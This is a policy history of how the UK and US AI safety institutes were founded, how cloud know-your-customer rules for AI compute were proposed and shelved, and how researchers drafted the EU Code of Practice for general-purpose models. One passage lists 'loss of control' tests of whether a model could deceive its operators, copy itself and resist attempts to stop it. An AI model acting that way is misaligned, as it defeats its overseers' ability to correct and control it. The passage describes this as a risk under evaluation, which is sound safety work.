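On 24 April, ministers gave the taskforce an initial £100 million. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money was for foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement, and the first pilots in public services would start within six months. Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan called safety and reliability the greatest capability Britain could develop, but the announcement did not mention access to companies' unreleased models. Matt Clifford, who chaired a government research funding agency, would advise on setting up the taskforce. He had already commented on a draft of Whittlestone and Clark's argument for measuring AI inside government.

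In May 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street (Perrigo, *Ground zero for AI safety*, 2025). In early June, on a trip to the United States, he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety (Alliance News, *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation*, 2023).

On 12 June, in *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) announced that the three companies would give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. He described the £100 million as safety funding and said it was more than any other government was spending. Seven weeks earlier, the government had presented the same money mainly as an investment in infrastructure and public services.

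### The proposal for a national laboratory

The next day, the Tony Blair Institute published *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023), which proposed a national laboratory with the placeholder name Sentinel. Tony Blair was a former Labour prime minister and William Hague a former Conservative leader, so the report had backing from senior figures in both main parties.

Sentinel's staff would develop tests for the most capable models and decide which ones to keep secret. They would also study how to contain dangerous systems, look for kinds of AI that are easier to interpret than language models, and help coordinate a slowdown if superintelligent AI seemed close. Blair and Hague thought nobody understood AI well enough to write lasting rules for it, so regulators would have to work closely with researchers.

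They also set conditions they called red lines. Sentinel would need a technical expert in charge, freedom to hire and form partnerships quickly, tight information security, and enough money to work at the frontier. For comparison, they noted that DeepMind had spent about £1 billion a year before its merger with Google's other AI researchers. They thought it better not to fund the laboratory at all than to give it too little money to matter.

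| | Taskforce, April 2023 | Sentinel, June 2023 | AI Safety Institute, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Build national capability and spread the use of AI | Test, understand and control advanced AI | Test advanced AI, research its safety and share information |
| Access to models | Not mentioned at launch | Voluntary at first, perhaps a legal requirement later | Voluntary |
| Role in regulation | None stated | "Brain" of a British and an international regulator | Advice only, with no say over releases |
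| Leadership | An expert chair | A technical expert, such as the head of a leading AI lab | A technology investor as chair, with a chief executive to follow |
| Money | £100 million to start | Enough to work at the frontier | The taskforce's 2024–25 budget every year to 2030, if still needed |

Parts of the report supported decisions that the government had already made. Blair and Hague praised the taskforce and recommended that its head report directly to the prime minister, but the government had already said in April that the taskforce would report to both the prime minister and the technology secretary. The decision to hold the summit and the companies' promise of access also came before the report, the promise by only a day. Blair and Hague added the idea of a permanent laboratory with testing as its main job and a future role in regulation.

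The report's ideas may have had influence before it was published in June. In *AI policy proposals from Tony Blair and William Hague*, a co-author recalled that the team started thinking about an AI paper as soon as it had published an earlier Blair–Hague report in February. Macon-Cooney and James Phillips, a former special adviser to the prime minister on science and technology, wrote the June report with colleagues. They could have passed on their ideas during the spring, but the dates alone don't show that they did.

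### The Bletchley summit

On 18 June, ministers appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* describes safety research before the summit as a key focus. Hogarth had been an early investor in Anthropic and agreed to sell personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. In September, the government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce.

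Sunak announced on 26 October that the taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute, and the summit opened at Bletchley Park on 1 November. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the institute the mission "to minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI. Ministers argued that companies' own tests followed no common standard, and that only governments had the secret knowledge needed for some national security tests. Donelan added in a letter to a House of Lords committee, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023), that such tests could also have legal consequences for private testers.

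The institute would start with four areas:

- capabilities that could help criminals or other attackers, for example in hacking or in acquiring weapons
- effects on society, such as biased outputs, manipulation and harm to democracy
- the strength of a model's safeguards and security
- loss of control, including whether a model could deceive its operators, copy itself and adapt to attempts to stop it

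The wording of the last item is close to "autonomous replication and adaptation", ARC Evals' term for what it had tested in GPT-4. Blair and Hague mentioned self-replicating AI only as something governments might ban. The content of the tests therefore seems to come more from evaluation researchers than from the Blair–Hague report.

The government wrote that the institute was not a regulator, would not declare any system safe and would not be responsible for release decisions. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the technology ministry kept the two purposes that had dominated the April announcement, using AI in public services and building up Britain's AI capabilities.

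The summit's participants wanted to invest in public testing capacity. They also wanted governments to work with companies on tests before and after release, according to UKAuthority's *UK government launches AI Safety Institute*. The countries present agreed to a joint report on the science of AI risk, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. Yoshua Bengio would chair it, and the new institute would host its secretariat.

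### The American institute

In April 2023, the AI company Anthropic made one of the clearest early requests for testing capacity in the US government. It asked for more funding for NIST and 22 more AI positions at the agency, about half of which NIST had already requested. Anthropic wanted NIST to build testbeds for assessing new models and called the idea "shovel ready", in contrast to proposals for a new regulator or a pause in development.

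In June, Anthropic (2023) went further in comments to a Commerce Department agency, calling for the government to require outside red teaming before release, possibly with NIST as a central tester. It advised building up good outside testing before imposing this requirement, because almost all the people with the necessary skills worked at private labs.

Executive Order 14110 gave NIST much of the work that Anthropic had described in April. It directed the agency to create benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity, to write guidelines for red teaming, and to help make test environments available. It also directed the Energy Department to build tools to check whether models could produce information that posed nuclear, biological or chemical threats. The order's section on NIST did not mention a new institute.

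Two days later, on 1 November, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the U.S. institute at Bletchley. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) presented it as a way to carry out the department's duties under the order. The institute would be part of NIST and work with the British institute.

Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher, worked at the institute from April 2024 to January 2025. In his talk *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025), he said the White House needed a body to design and run the tests that companies had accepted in their voluntary commitments. He recalled that Britain had already announced its institute when Vice President Kamala Harris said at the summit that the United States would create one too. The US institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from the White House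 and had been a "driving force" behind the order, according to VentureBeat's *Biden appoints AI Safety Institute leaders as NIST funding concerns linger*.

In April 2024, after the decision, the Federation of American Scientists (2024) and four other organisations sent Congress a letter asking it to prioritise funding for NIST, including the institute. More than 80 groups signed, including companies, universities and nonprofits.

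### Access, staff and money

Neither institute could compel a company to hand over a model. A week after Sunak's speech, The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that outsiders did not know what the companies had agreed to share. The companies had also made their promise to the taskforce, and in November the government said only that it would seek the same access for the institute.

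In August 2024, the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to new models before and after release, as Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) reported. NIST planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with the British institute.

Reich thought the companies had good reasons to take part. They could say that they weren't the only ones judging their models, and they might be in a better legal position if a model later caused a disaster. But people might also mistake a few narrow tests for government approval. Reich said the staff always took care to explain that they did not certify models as safe.

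The British institute had far more secure resources. By February 2024, the AI Safety Institute had 23 technical researchers, planned to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year, and had begun testing models before their release. Its chief technology officer had come from OpenAI. After being renamed the AI Security Institute, it reported more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, and priority access to government supercomputers. Its annual funding was about a fifteenth of DeepMind's old budget, but DeepMind was also building models, so the comparison exaggerates the shortfall.

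Congress never authorised or funded the American institute. Reich said it ran on "couch change" left over in the Commerce Department's budget and always had a very small staff. Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, was its head of AI safety. Stanford continued to pay Reich, under a law that lets outside organisations pay for people to work in the federal government.

In November 2024, the two institutes published their first joint evaluation, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to a timeline by the EA Crux Project. They also tested its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In March 2025, Anthropic (2025) told the US government that this model was worryingly better at supporting some aspects of biological weapons development. Anthropic said it had found this in its own tests and confirmed it in voluntary exercises with both institutes. Although this is the company's account, it is evidence that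 the institutes could check a developer's findings. Anthropic argued that testing should become compulsory if there was evidence of critical national security risks, and that the government first needed to be able to produce and assess that evidence.

Voluntary access still had limits in May 2026, when The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the British institute's researchers received no information about how companies trained their leading models. The institute also kept much of its research private and shared it only with certain agencies and companies. Most of its staff could earn no more than £145,000 a year, and many had turned down pay packages worth millions.

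### An international network

In November 2024, government bodies from ten founding members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Members included Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, the United States and the European Union. The network was meant to improve methods of testing AI and spread them to more countries.

Reich described two ways to choose the members. One was to base the network on democracy and human rights, which would bring together like-minded allies and leave out China. The other was to base it on open science and admit any government that wanted to join, because every country has an interest in preventing dangers such as biological attacks. China was not among the network's first ten members.

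The network linked separate national institutes and did not regulate anyone, which made it much looser than the one Blair and Hague had wanted. They had imagined other countries joining Sentinel, which would take on an international regulatory role within five years, much like the International Atomic Energy Agency's role in nuclear energy.

### New names in 2025

In February 2025, the British government renamed its testing institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Hogarth told Fortune (2025) that "the Institute's focus from the start has been on security". But Fortune pointed out that the institute had also worked on the manipulation of public opinion and on bias in AI used by transport and emergency services, and had invited grant applications on these subjects.

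The founding paper supports Fortune's objection, since it listed biased outputs and other effects on society among the four test areas. It also placed both safety and security within the institute's scope, so the new name made a real but fairly narrow change of direction look larger than it was. Reich saw the change as mainly branding.

The American institute was less secure, but it stayed open after Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In March, Reich said that Kelly had left but most of the staff remained, and knew of no company that had withdrawn from voluntary testing. Reich hoped that the institute's narrow focus on national security would appeal to the new administration, and worried more that general cuts to recently hired federal employees would damage it by accident. On 3 June, the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to the EA Crux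 Project.

Both institutes kept their government testers and their voluntary access to models. By 2026, the British institute was the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026). Neither institute had become a regulator, the role Blair and Hague had wanted Sentinel to take on. Outside red teaming was still not a general condition of release, although Anthropic had proposed making it one in 2023.

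### Think tanks or ministers

The best argument that the Blair–Hague report influenced the government is that it called for a permanent laboratory, Sentinel, more than four months before the government turned the taskforce into a permanent institute. The institute also resembled Sentinel in testing the most capable models, recruiting scientists and working closely with companies.

But many people might have chosen these features for such a body, and the AI Council had asked for a proving ground two months before the report appeared. The institute's founding plan did not include the more distinctive parts of Sentinel, such as its regulatory role and its search for alternatives to language models. Phillips also wanted the taskforce to argue for "kill switches" on advanced models, but arguing for them was not among the institute's stated functions.

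The dates suggest that the idea for the British institute more likely came from ministers and their advisers than from Blair and Hague. The government had created the taskforce, announced the summit and secured the companies' promise before Blair and Hague published anything about Sentinel. The summit then gave both governments a deadline. Sunak announced the British institute six days before the summit opened, and Raimondo announced the American one on its first day, although Biden's order had not called for an institute. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (News Times, 2026) credits Sunak with creating the British institute, and he told its reporter that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

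The United States set up its testing institute without any equivalent of the Sentinel report, which suggests that Britain could have done so too. The comparison is imperfect because American officials knew about the British plan and were preparing to attend the same summit. Still, British ministers would probably have announced some kind of testing body in time for Bletchley even if Blair and Hague had not written the report.

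Their report may have mattered more for the institute's survival. Many bodies that a prime minister creates for a summit would be easy for the next government to close, but a former Labour prime minister had publicly called for a very similar institute. Labour won the general election in July 2024 and kept it.

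## 2021 to 2026: identity checks on cloud customers

In January 2021, in the last days of his first term, Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) traces the order to the SolarWinds hack, which came to light in 2020. Hackers linked to Russia had broken into US and allied government networks, partly by hijacking Microsoft's cloud services.

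The order was a response to hacking, not AI. Brundage and colleagues had suggested a year earlier that cloud providers extend their customer checks to cover AI misuse, but nothing indicates that the White House drew on their report. Industry pushback then stalled the rules early in the Biden administration. By the time AI researchers turned to know-your-customer (KYC) requirements for cloud providers in 2023, the government had already adopted the basic idea but failed to carry it out.

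### What AI researchers added

Identity checks meant to stop hackers have to cover almost every foreign account, because an attack may need only a few servers. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, so cloud providers checking for AI developers can ignore nearly all customers and examine the rest closely.

Researchers also saw a gap in the US export controls introduced in October 2022, which stopped Nvidia from selling its most advanced chips to Chinese companies but still let them rent the same chips through the cloud. Microsoft's Brad Smith called for KYC checks on AI in May 2023, and CSET published options for controlling cloud access in June. In July, a member of Congress introduced a bill to ban anyone in China from using controlled chips remotely.

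That October, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) turned the idea into a detailed scheme for the Commerce Department to run. Janet Egan was then at the Harvard Kennedy School. She and Heim opposed a complete ban because they thought it would push Chinese companies towards their own technology or suppliers elsewhere. They argued that the United States loses control of a chip once it leaves the country, but a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time.

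### How the scheme would work

Customers, whether American or foreign, would have to pass the checks if they used more than a set amount of compute. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which only a handful of models had reached. The government would review the threshold regularly, and might lower it if algorithms improved or raise it if defences against misuse did. Egan and Heim left open whether to include companies that train models in their own data centres.

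Cloud companies bill by the hour for each chip, so they can estimate a customer's total compute from their own records. Take GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and the rate in Clark's cost estimate, 2.88 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per chip per hour. The threshold is then

(2 × 10<sup>25</sup>) ÷ (2.88 × 10<sup>18</sup>) ≈ 6.9 million chip-hours.

A customer with 10,000 chips would reach the threshold in about 29 days. Egan and Heim suggested warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, which this customer would receive after about 14 and 23 days. If the customer had not passed the checks by day 29, the provider would cut off access. Egan and Heim expected most providers to know about such customers much sooner, because anyone who wants thousands of chips usually has to negotiate with a sales team. Developers of some smaller models could also reach the threshold, because their experiments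 count too and can bring a project's total compute to two to four times that of the training run.

The provider would record the customer's registered name and address, tax number, directors and board members. It would also identify every beneficial owner, meaning anyone who controls the company or owns at least 25% of it, and check the details against government registries. The customer would describe in general terms how it planned to use the compute, and the provider would watch for use that did not fit the description.

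The provider would keep most of this information and report a customer to the government only if the customer matched a "high-risk" profile. Egan and Heim's suggested warning signs included close ties to a country of concern, funding from an unclear source, a request for far more compute than the leading models needed, and a place on the US government's Entity List, which names foreign organisations subject to special export restrictions.

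A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme with help from NIST and FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime agency, and could order a provider to stop serving a customer. Egan and Heim based their case for penalties on banking. For more than a decade after 1972, regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. The banking scheme is also expensive to supervise. The 2024 federal budget allocated $229 million to FinCEN, though the new unit would have far fewer customers to follow.

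### Ten days before Biden's order

Egan and Heim's paper appeared ten days before President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order created reporting duties for developers and required the Commerce Department to propose rules for cloud companies by 28 January 2024. The companies would have to identify their foreign customers and report any who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Until the department chose another definition, that meant a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

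The structure closely resembles one of Egan and Heim's recommendations, which was to build on Trump's 2021 order with light checks for all cloud customers and thorough ones above a compute threshold. But ten days is very little time for a new paper to influence a long executive order.

An earlier draft could have reached the White House, but the paper contains no evidence that one did. Its acknowledgements thank colleagues at GovAI and name no officials. Its references include a page that Egan and Heim consulted on 18 October, so they were still working on the text 12 days before the signing. Private conversations with officials would not necessarily appear in the acknowledgements or references.

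Other routes are at least as plausible. Microsoft had publicly asked for KYC checks, and RAND staff had reportedly supplied drafts for the part of the order that includes the cloud provisions. Egan and Heim also wrote that Microsoft and other researchers had already proposed the concept. They worked out its details, but the order left most of those to the Commerce Department.

### The Commerce Department's proposal

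The department published its proposed rule on 29 January 2024. The proposal implemented both Trump's order and Biden's, according to the law firm Akin's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024).

| | Egan and Heim, October 2023 | Commerce Department, January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Compute use at about the level of GPT-4's training | An account, for identity checks; training a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity, for reports |
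| Customers | American and foreign | Foreign only, including customers of foreign resellers |
| Records | Company documents, directors, beneficial owners and purpose | Names, addresses, payment details, phone numbers, internet addresses and beneficial owners |
| Reports | Customers that match a high-risk profile | Known large training runs, with expected compute, dates, facts about the model and the customer's security practices |
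| Penalties | Substantial fines for deliberate violations, and orders to stop serving a customer | Civil and criminal penalties under the emergency-powers law behind the rule, and orders to close or refuse an account |

The proposal's identity checks resembled the light ones Egan and Heim had suggested for all cloud customers, but applied only to foreign customers. Biden's order already required American developers to report large training runs directly to the government. Reports from cloud companies would have given the government a second source, which could reveal a developer that had failed to report.

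Six weeks before the proposal came out, Heim and Egan (2023) told the department what they thought Biden's order lacked. They wrote *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* in response to a question about export controls. They supported the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold, although it was well above the one they had suggested in October.

They were concerned that the order tied cloud reports to cyberattacks. For the time being, any model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations counted, but a later definition might leave out models that were dangerous in other ways. The proposed rule kept the focus on cyber activity. They also wanted export rules to stop companies on the Entity List from renting above-threshold compute without a licence, because identifying such a customer would not by itself make the rental illegal.

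Customers could also split a large project among several cloud companies. Bank customers had similarly broken up transactions to stay below a $10,000 reporting limit. Heim and Egan proposed that providers share information about customers approaching the threshold. A cryptographic method would let two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. Providers would also tell the department every six months how much compute each region was renting. A sudden rise in small rentals from China might show that developers there were splitting up their work.

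In March 2024, Heim, Egan and several co-authors extended the argument in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They wanted cloud companies to secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers were doing and help enforce rules.

### Privacy, cost and foreign customers

Cloud companies already collect customers' names and addresses and can see when a customer uses a lot of computing power. Allison and Triolo pointed out that the companies do not normally know how a customer tests its models or whether hackers have breached its systems. The companies would probably have to ask, and it was unclear how they could verify the answers. The department asked companies what the checks would cost.

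Egan and Heim had tried to answer the privacy objection in advance. Providers could apply their threshold using only billing data, and could often distinguish training from everyday use from the number of chips a customer ordered and how they were connected, without reading anyone's code or data. This is a good defence of their threshold, but a weaker one of the Commerce Department's proposal, which also required details of foreign companies' models and security.

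A group of French AI experts objected to giving the US government this information at all. They warned President Macron that the American plans threatened privacy and trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance". Allison and Triolo thought the French AI company Mistral might have influenced that view. They noted that US officials could reply that the AI reports would at first affect only a few foreign companies, and that most of the important ones in friendly democracies had already agreed to share information about training.

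Allison and Triolo suggested that developers report to their own governments, which would exchange selected information. American cloud companies would then only have to confirm that a developer had reported. They also noted that both executive orders relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind US sanctions, and that some scholars feared overusing it would invite a court challenge that could weaken the whole sanctions system. Still, they thought complaints from companies and allies were unlikely to stop the rule.

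### Export controls instead

The rule stalled, though it is unclear whether the complaints were the reason. The consultation closed on 29 April 2024, and the department was expected to finish the rule by the end of the year. In March 2025, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as a proposal. The department appears to have shelved the rule, since there is no public sign that it had completed or formally withdrawn it by December 2026. Trump had removed one of the rule's two legal bases by revoking Biden's order, but the other was his own order from 2021.

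By then, the government was concentrating on China's access to chips. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The rule was also meant to restrict China's use of data centres in other countries, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026). In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. *Throwing Away the Toaster*, an article in the National Law Review, said that dropping the rule before replacing it would leave no export control on renting out computing power.

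The research firm Kharon reported that cloud companies might still need a licence if they knew that a Chinese company's AI work was linked to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. But as late as July 2026, data centres in Southeast Asia and the Middle East could generally rent advanced chips to Chinese customers, according to the law firm Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

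Congress tried to close this gap with the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed 369 to 22 in January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The bill would let the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security regulate remote access to controlled chips, but it leaves the bureau to decide which customers and chips to cover. Advocacy groups and think tanks supported the bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation urged senators to pass it in its *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026), and *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommended a broader definition of cloud infrastructure.

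On 19 November 2026, before the Senate acted, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect as an interim rule and rescinded the Diffusion Rule. The Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the new rule, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

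Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if they know that it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so the threshold is about

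12,000,000 ÷ (2,000 × 8) = 750 chips.

At Clark's rate, 750 chips would take about a year to do 1.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, close to GPT-4's estimated training compute. The new threshold therefore applies to much smaller amounts of compute than the 10<sup>26</sup> operations in Biden's order.

The rule requires customer checks, including checks for direct or indirect Chinese ownership. But these checks are mainly for identifying who needs a licence, and the rule exempts computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops. It keeps little of the original safety purpose, which was to tell the government who was training powerful models anywhere in the world. It is also stricter towards China than Egan and Heim recommended in 2023. They wanted to restrict only organisations on the Entity List at first, and to extend the limits to other customers if the risks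 became serious.

In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to add remote-access language to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress had not yet passed the bill.

### What companies do voluntarily

Egan and Heim thought many cloud companies already ran something like know-your-customer (KYC) checks on large orders to make sure they would be paid, and tried to stop customers from opening several accounts to get around their terms. Such checks may show who pays for the chips, but not who ultimately controls the customer or what model it is training.

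The Cloud Security Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, would let providers report to the Commerce Department suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). The bill is much weaker than the 2024 proposal, which would have required reports on large training runs.

Nvidia has gone further than the law requires in one respect. According to Faisal, it announced in late November that specialist cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits. Auditors would still need the cloud companies' records to find out who was renting the chips.

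## 2024 to 2026: researchers draft the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act sets duties for the most capable models, which it calls models with systemic risk, but left much of the detail to be worked out later. Article 55 sets out the main duties in four short clauses and does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much. The European Commission's AI Office asked a group of independent experts, most of them academics, to draft the missing details.

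### Why the Act needed a code

CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that the AI Act is a product safety law. Such laws rely heavily on harmonised standards, which are detailed technical rules that European standards bodies write and manufacturers can follow to show that they comply. No such standards existed for general-purpose models, which were added to the Act late, so Article 56 provided for a code of practice to serve until standards were ready.

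Signing the code is voluntary. A developer that does not sign must still meet the duties behind it and show that it complies in some other way, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty, although following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance.

### Thirteen drafters and a thousand participants

Drafting began on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 participants, including AI companies, copyright holders, academics and civil society groups. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk. The AI Office appointed 13 chairs and vice-chairs to write the text, nine of whom led the systemic risk groups.

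| Working group | Chair | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Matthias Samwald, Medical University of Vienna | Marta Ziosi, University of Oxford; Alexander Zacherl, independent designer |
| Technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio, University of Montreal and the Mila institute | Daniel Privitera, KIRA Center, Berlin; Nitarshan Rajkumar, University of Cambridge |
| Governance | Marietje Schaake, Stanford University | Anka Reuel, Stanford University; Markus Anderljung, GovAI |

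None of these employers builds frontier models, and the AI Office required the chairs to have no financial interest in the outcome. To influence earlier policies, researchers had to persuade an official or a company to use their ideas. For the Code, they wrote the text themselves, with legal advice from the AI Office, and the Commission and member states then decided whether it was adequate.

The chairs published *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) on 14 November and gave participants two weeks to comment. They received 354 responses and published *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on 19 December, three weeks after comments closed. In it they warned that some passages might be unchanged only because they had not had time to reconsider them. A third draft followed in March 2025, and the Commission published the final code on 10 July, ten weeks after the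 Act's deadline.

The second draft includes notes on why the chairs changed particular passages, but the notes attribute requests only to "some respondents." Provisions are therefore easier to trace to earlier published work than to a particular nonprofit's submission.

### The safety framework

The chairs made a safety framework compulsory for signatories, although Article 55 does not mention such frameworks and the Act's preamble mentions risk-management policies only as an example of what a developer might do. They listed the Seoul commitments among the sources for the first draft and also proposed "if-then" requirements.

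The chairs suggested that companies collect evidence of risk during training at regular milestones, for example at "every four-fold increase in effective compute". This example points to Anthropic's influence in particular, because Anthropic's 2023 policy used the same interval and the same unusual measure, whereas OpenAI's used a twofold increase. The final code dropped the number and lets each company choose its own trigger points, which can be based on time, compute or the stage of development.

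Some respondents found the framework's scope and structure unclear, so the chairs added an outline and performance indicators to the second draft. One indicator was the percentage of risk tiers for which the company had either described its safeguards or stated that none yet existed. The target was 100%, which a company could have met by stating that it had no safeguards for any tier. The chairs left the indicators out of *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and strengthened the reporting duties instead, so removing the indicators probably did little to weaken the code.

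The final text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a framework to cover:

- when the company will run extra tests, and why
- its risk tiers, and the safeguards a model needs at each one
- a forecast of when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far
- whether governments or other outsiders influence decisions to go ahead with a model
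- who in the company is responsible for each task, and how it will update the framework

The AI Office receives the full document within five business days of its confirmation, and the company must review it at least once a year. Under the first draft, companies would have published their frameworks and their reports on each model, with sensitive passages removed. The final code requires them to publish only summaries, and only where necessary. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a civil society group that took part in the drafting, says it warned in March 2025 that the code was moving away from transparency and the protection of fundamental rights.

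The first draft also required companies to send the AI Office the same risk report that they used for their own decisions. Respondents objected that this would be onerous, and that company lawyers might insist on approving research into risks before staff could begin it. The chairs found this persuasive and dropped the requirement. The worry about lawyers was realistic, but the requirement would have made it harder for a company to give the regulator a more reassuring report than it gave its own managers.

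### Risk tiers and the decision to stop

A risk tier is a level of danger, usually defined by what a model can do. It serves the same purpose as the "limits" in ARC Evals' template for responsible scaling policies. The first draft required at least one tier at which the risk would be intolerable without safeguards. The chairs asked readers whether any standard for setting tiers was emerging.

The second draft of the Code asked companies to define their risk tiers, where possible, on a "fixed and comparable scale" and to follow any AI Office guidance on what level of risk was unacceptable. A common scale would have let a regulator see whether one company's limits were looser than another's. The final provision on tiers omits this scale. Each company sets its own tiers, which must be measurable and based on capabilities, and must include at least one that the model has not reached. One company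 could set its top biology tier at a model that helps a graduate match an expert, and another at a model that helps someone with no scientific training. Both could comply if they justified their choices.

The rule on when a company must stop became stricter. Under the first draft, a company could have continued past its own stopping point by presenting a cost-benefit analysis. The final rule allows a company to develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin in case the tests missed something. ARC Evals and Anthropic had both included some form of exception for a company whose competitors are pressing ahead, but the final rule has none.

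The company still makes the judgement, as it did under the Seoul commitments, but it must now send the AI Office a detailed justification and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This gives the regulator something specific to dispute.

The chapter also follows the steps of ordinary risk management, as Simeon Campos, who founded the nonprofit SaferAI, had wanted the first company policies to do. Many industries follow the same steps, so the resemblance is weak evidence that SaferAI influenced the text. Campos had also demanded numerical probabilities. Under the code, companies must estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, but they can use a rating such as "moderate" instead of a number.

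### External evaluation

Outside testing was the most contested of the three provisions. The first draft called for companies to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing" by the AI Office or other suitable evaluators before releasing a model. The chairs recognised that the field was immature and asked when such testing might be unnecessary or even counterproductive.

By the third draft, industry bodies were calling external risk assessments "burdensome", Slaughter and May reported. A submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, gives the argument in detail. The Act's preamble lets developers choose between internal and external testing, so a compulsory outside test would go beyond the law. There were also few qualified assessors and no agreed way to tell whether their tests were valid. The submission proposed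 that the code merely encourage outside testing, and only if three conditions were met:

1. The model poses risks that existing models do not.
2. The company lacks the expertise to assess them itself.
3. It can find qualified assessors.

The chairs kept outside testing as the default but exempted companies in two situations. A company does not need an outside evaluator if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been assessed or was on the market before the code appeared. It is also exempt if it cannot find a qualified evaluator after a proper search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. These exemptions resemble the first and third conditions, but the chairs had been asking about exceptions since November 2024 and may have reached them independently. They rejected the second condition, which would have exempted the largest companies because those companies have the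 most in-house expertise.

The final text also addresses several problems that evaluators had faced. It gives 20 business days as an adequate testing period for most risks, whereas OpenAI's testers reportedly had only days in early 2025. Evaluators should get enough computing power and, where appropriate, access to the model's reasoning and to a version with few safeguards. The company may not store or analyse their test runs without permission.

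The code is weakest on publication. After a model's release, a company must give some independent evaluators free access and cannot normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. The code sets no such limit for tests before release. It says evaluators should control publication of those results, but it also protects existing confidentiality agreements. In June 2026, almost a year after the code appeared, METR still needed OpenAI's approval to publish.

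### Complaints about influence

In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that large technology companies had privileged access to the drafting. The AI Office had held workshops for model developers alone, besides the meetings open to everyone. The first took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft, so developers could speak to the chairs before most participants had a text to discuss. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) gave the reason that the code was addressed mainly to these companies. The Commission had also promised to share the minutes with all participants, which would let nonprofits read what the companies had argued but not respond during the workshops.

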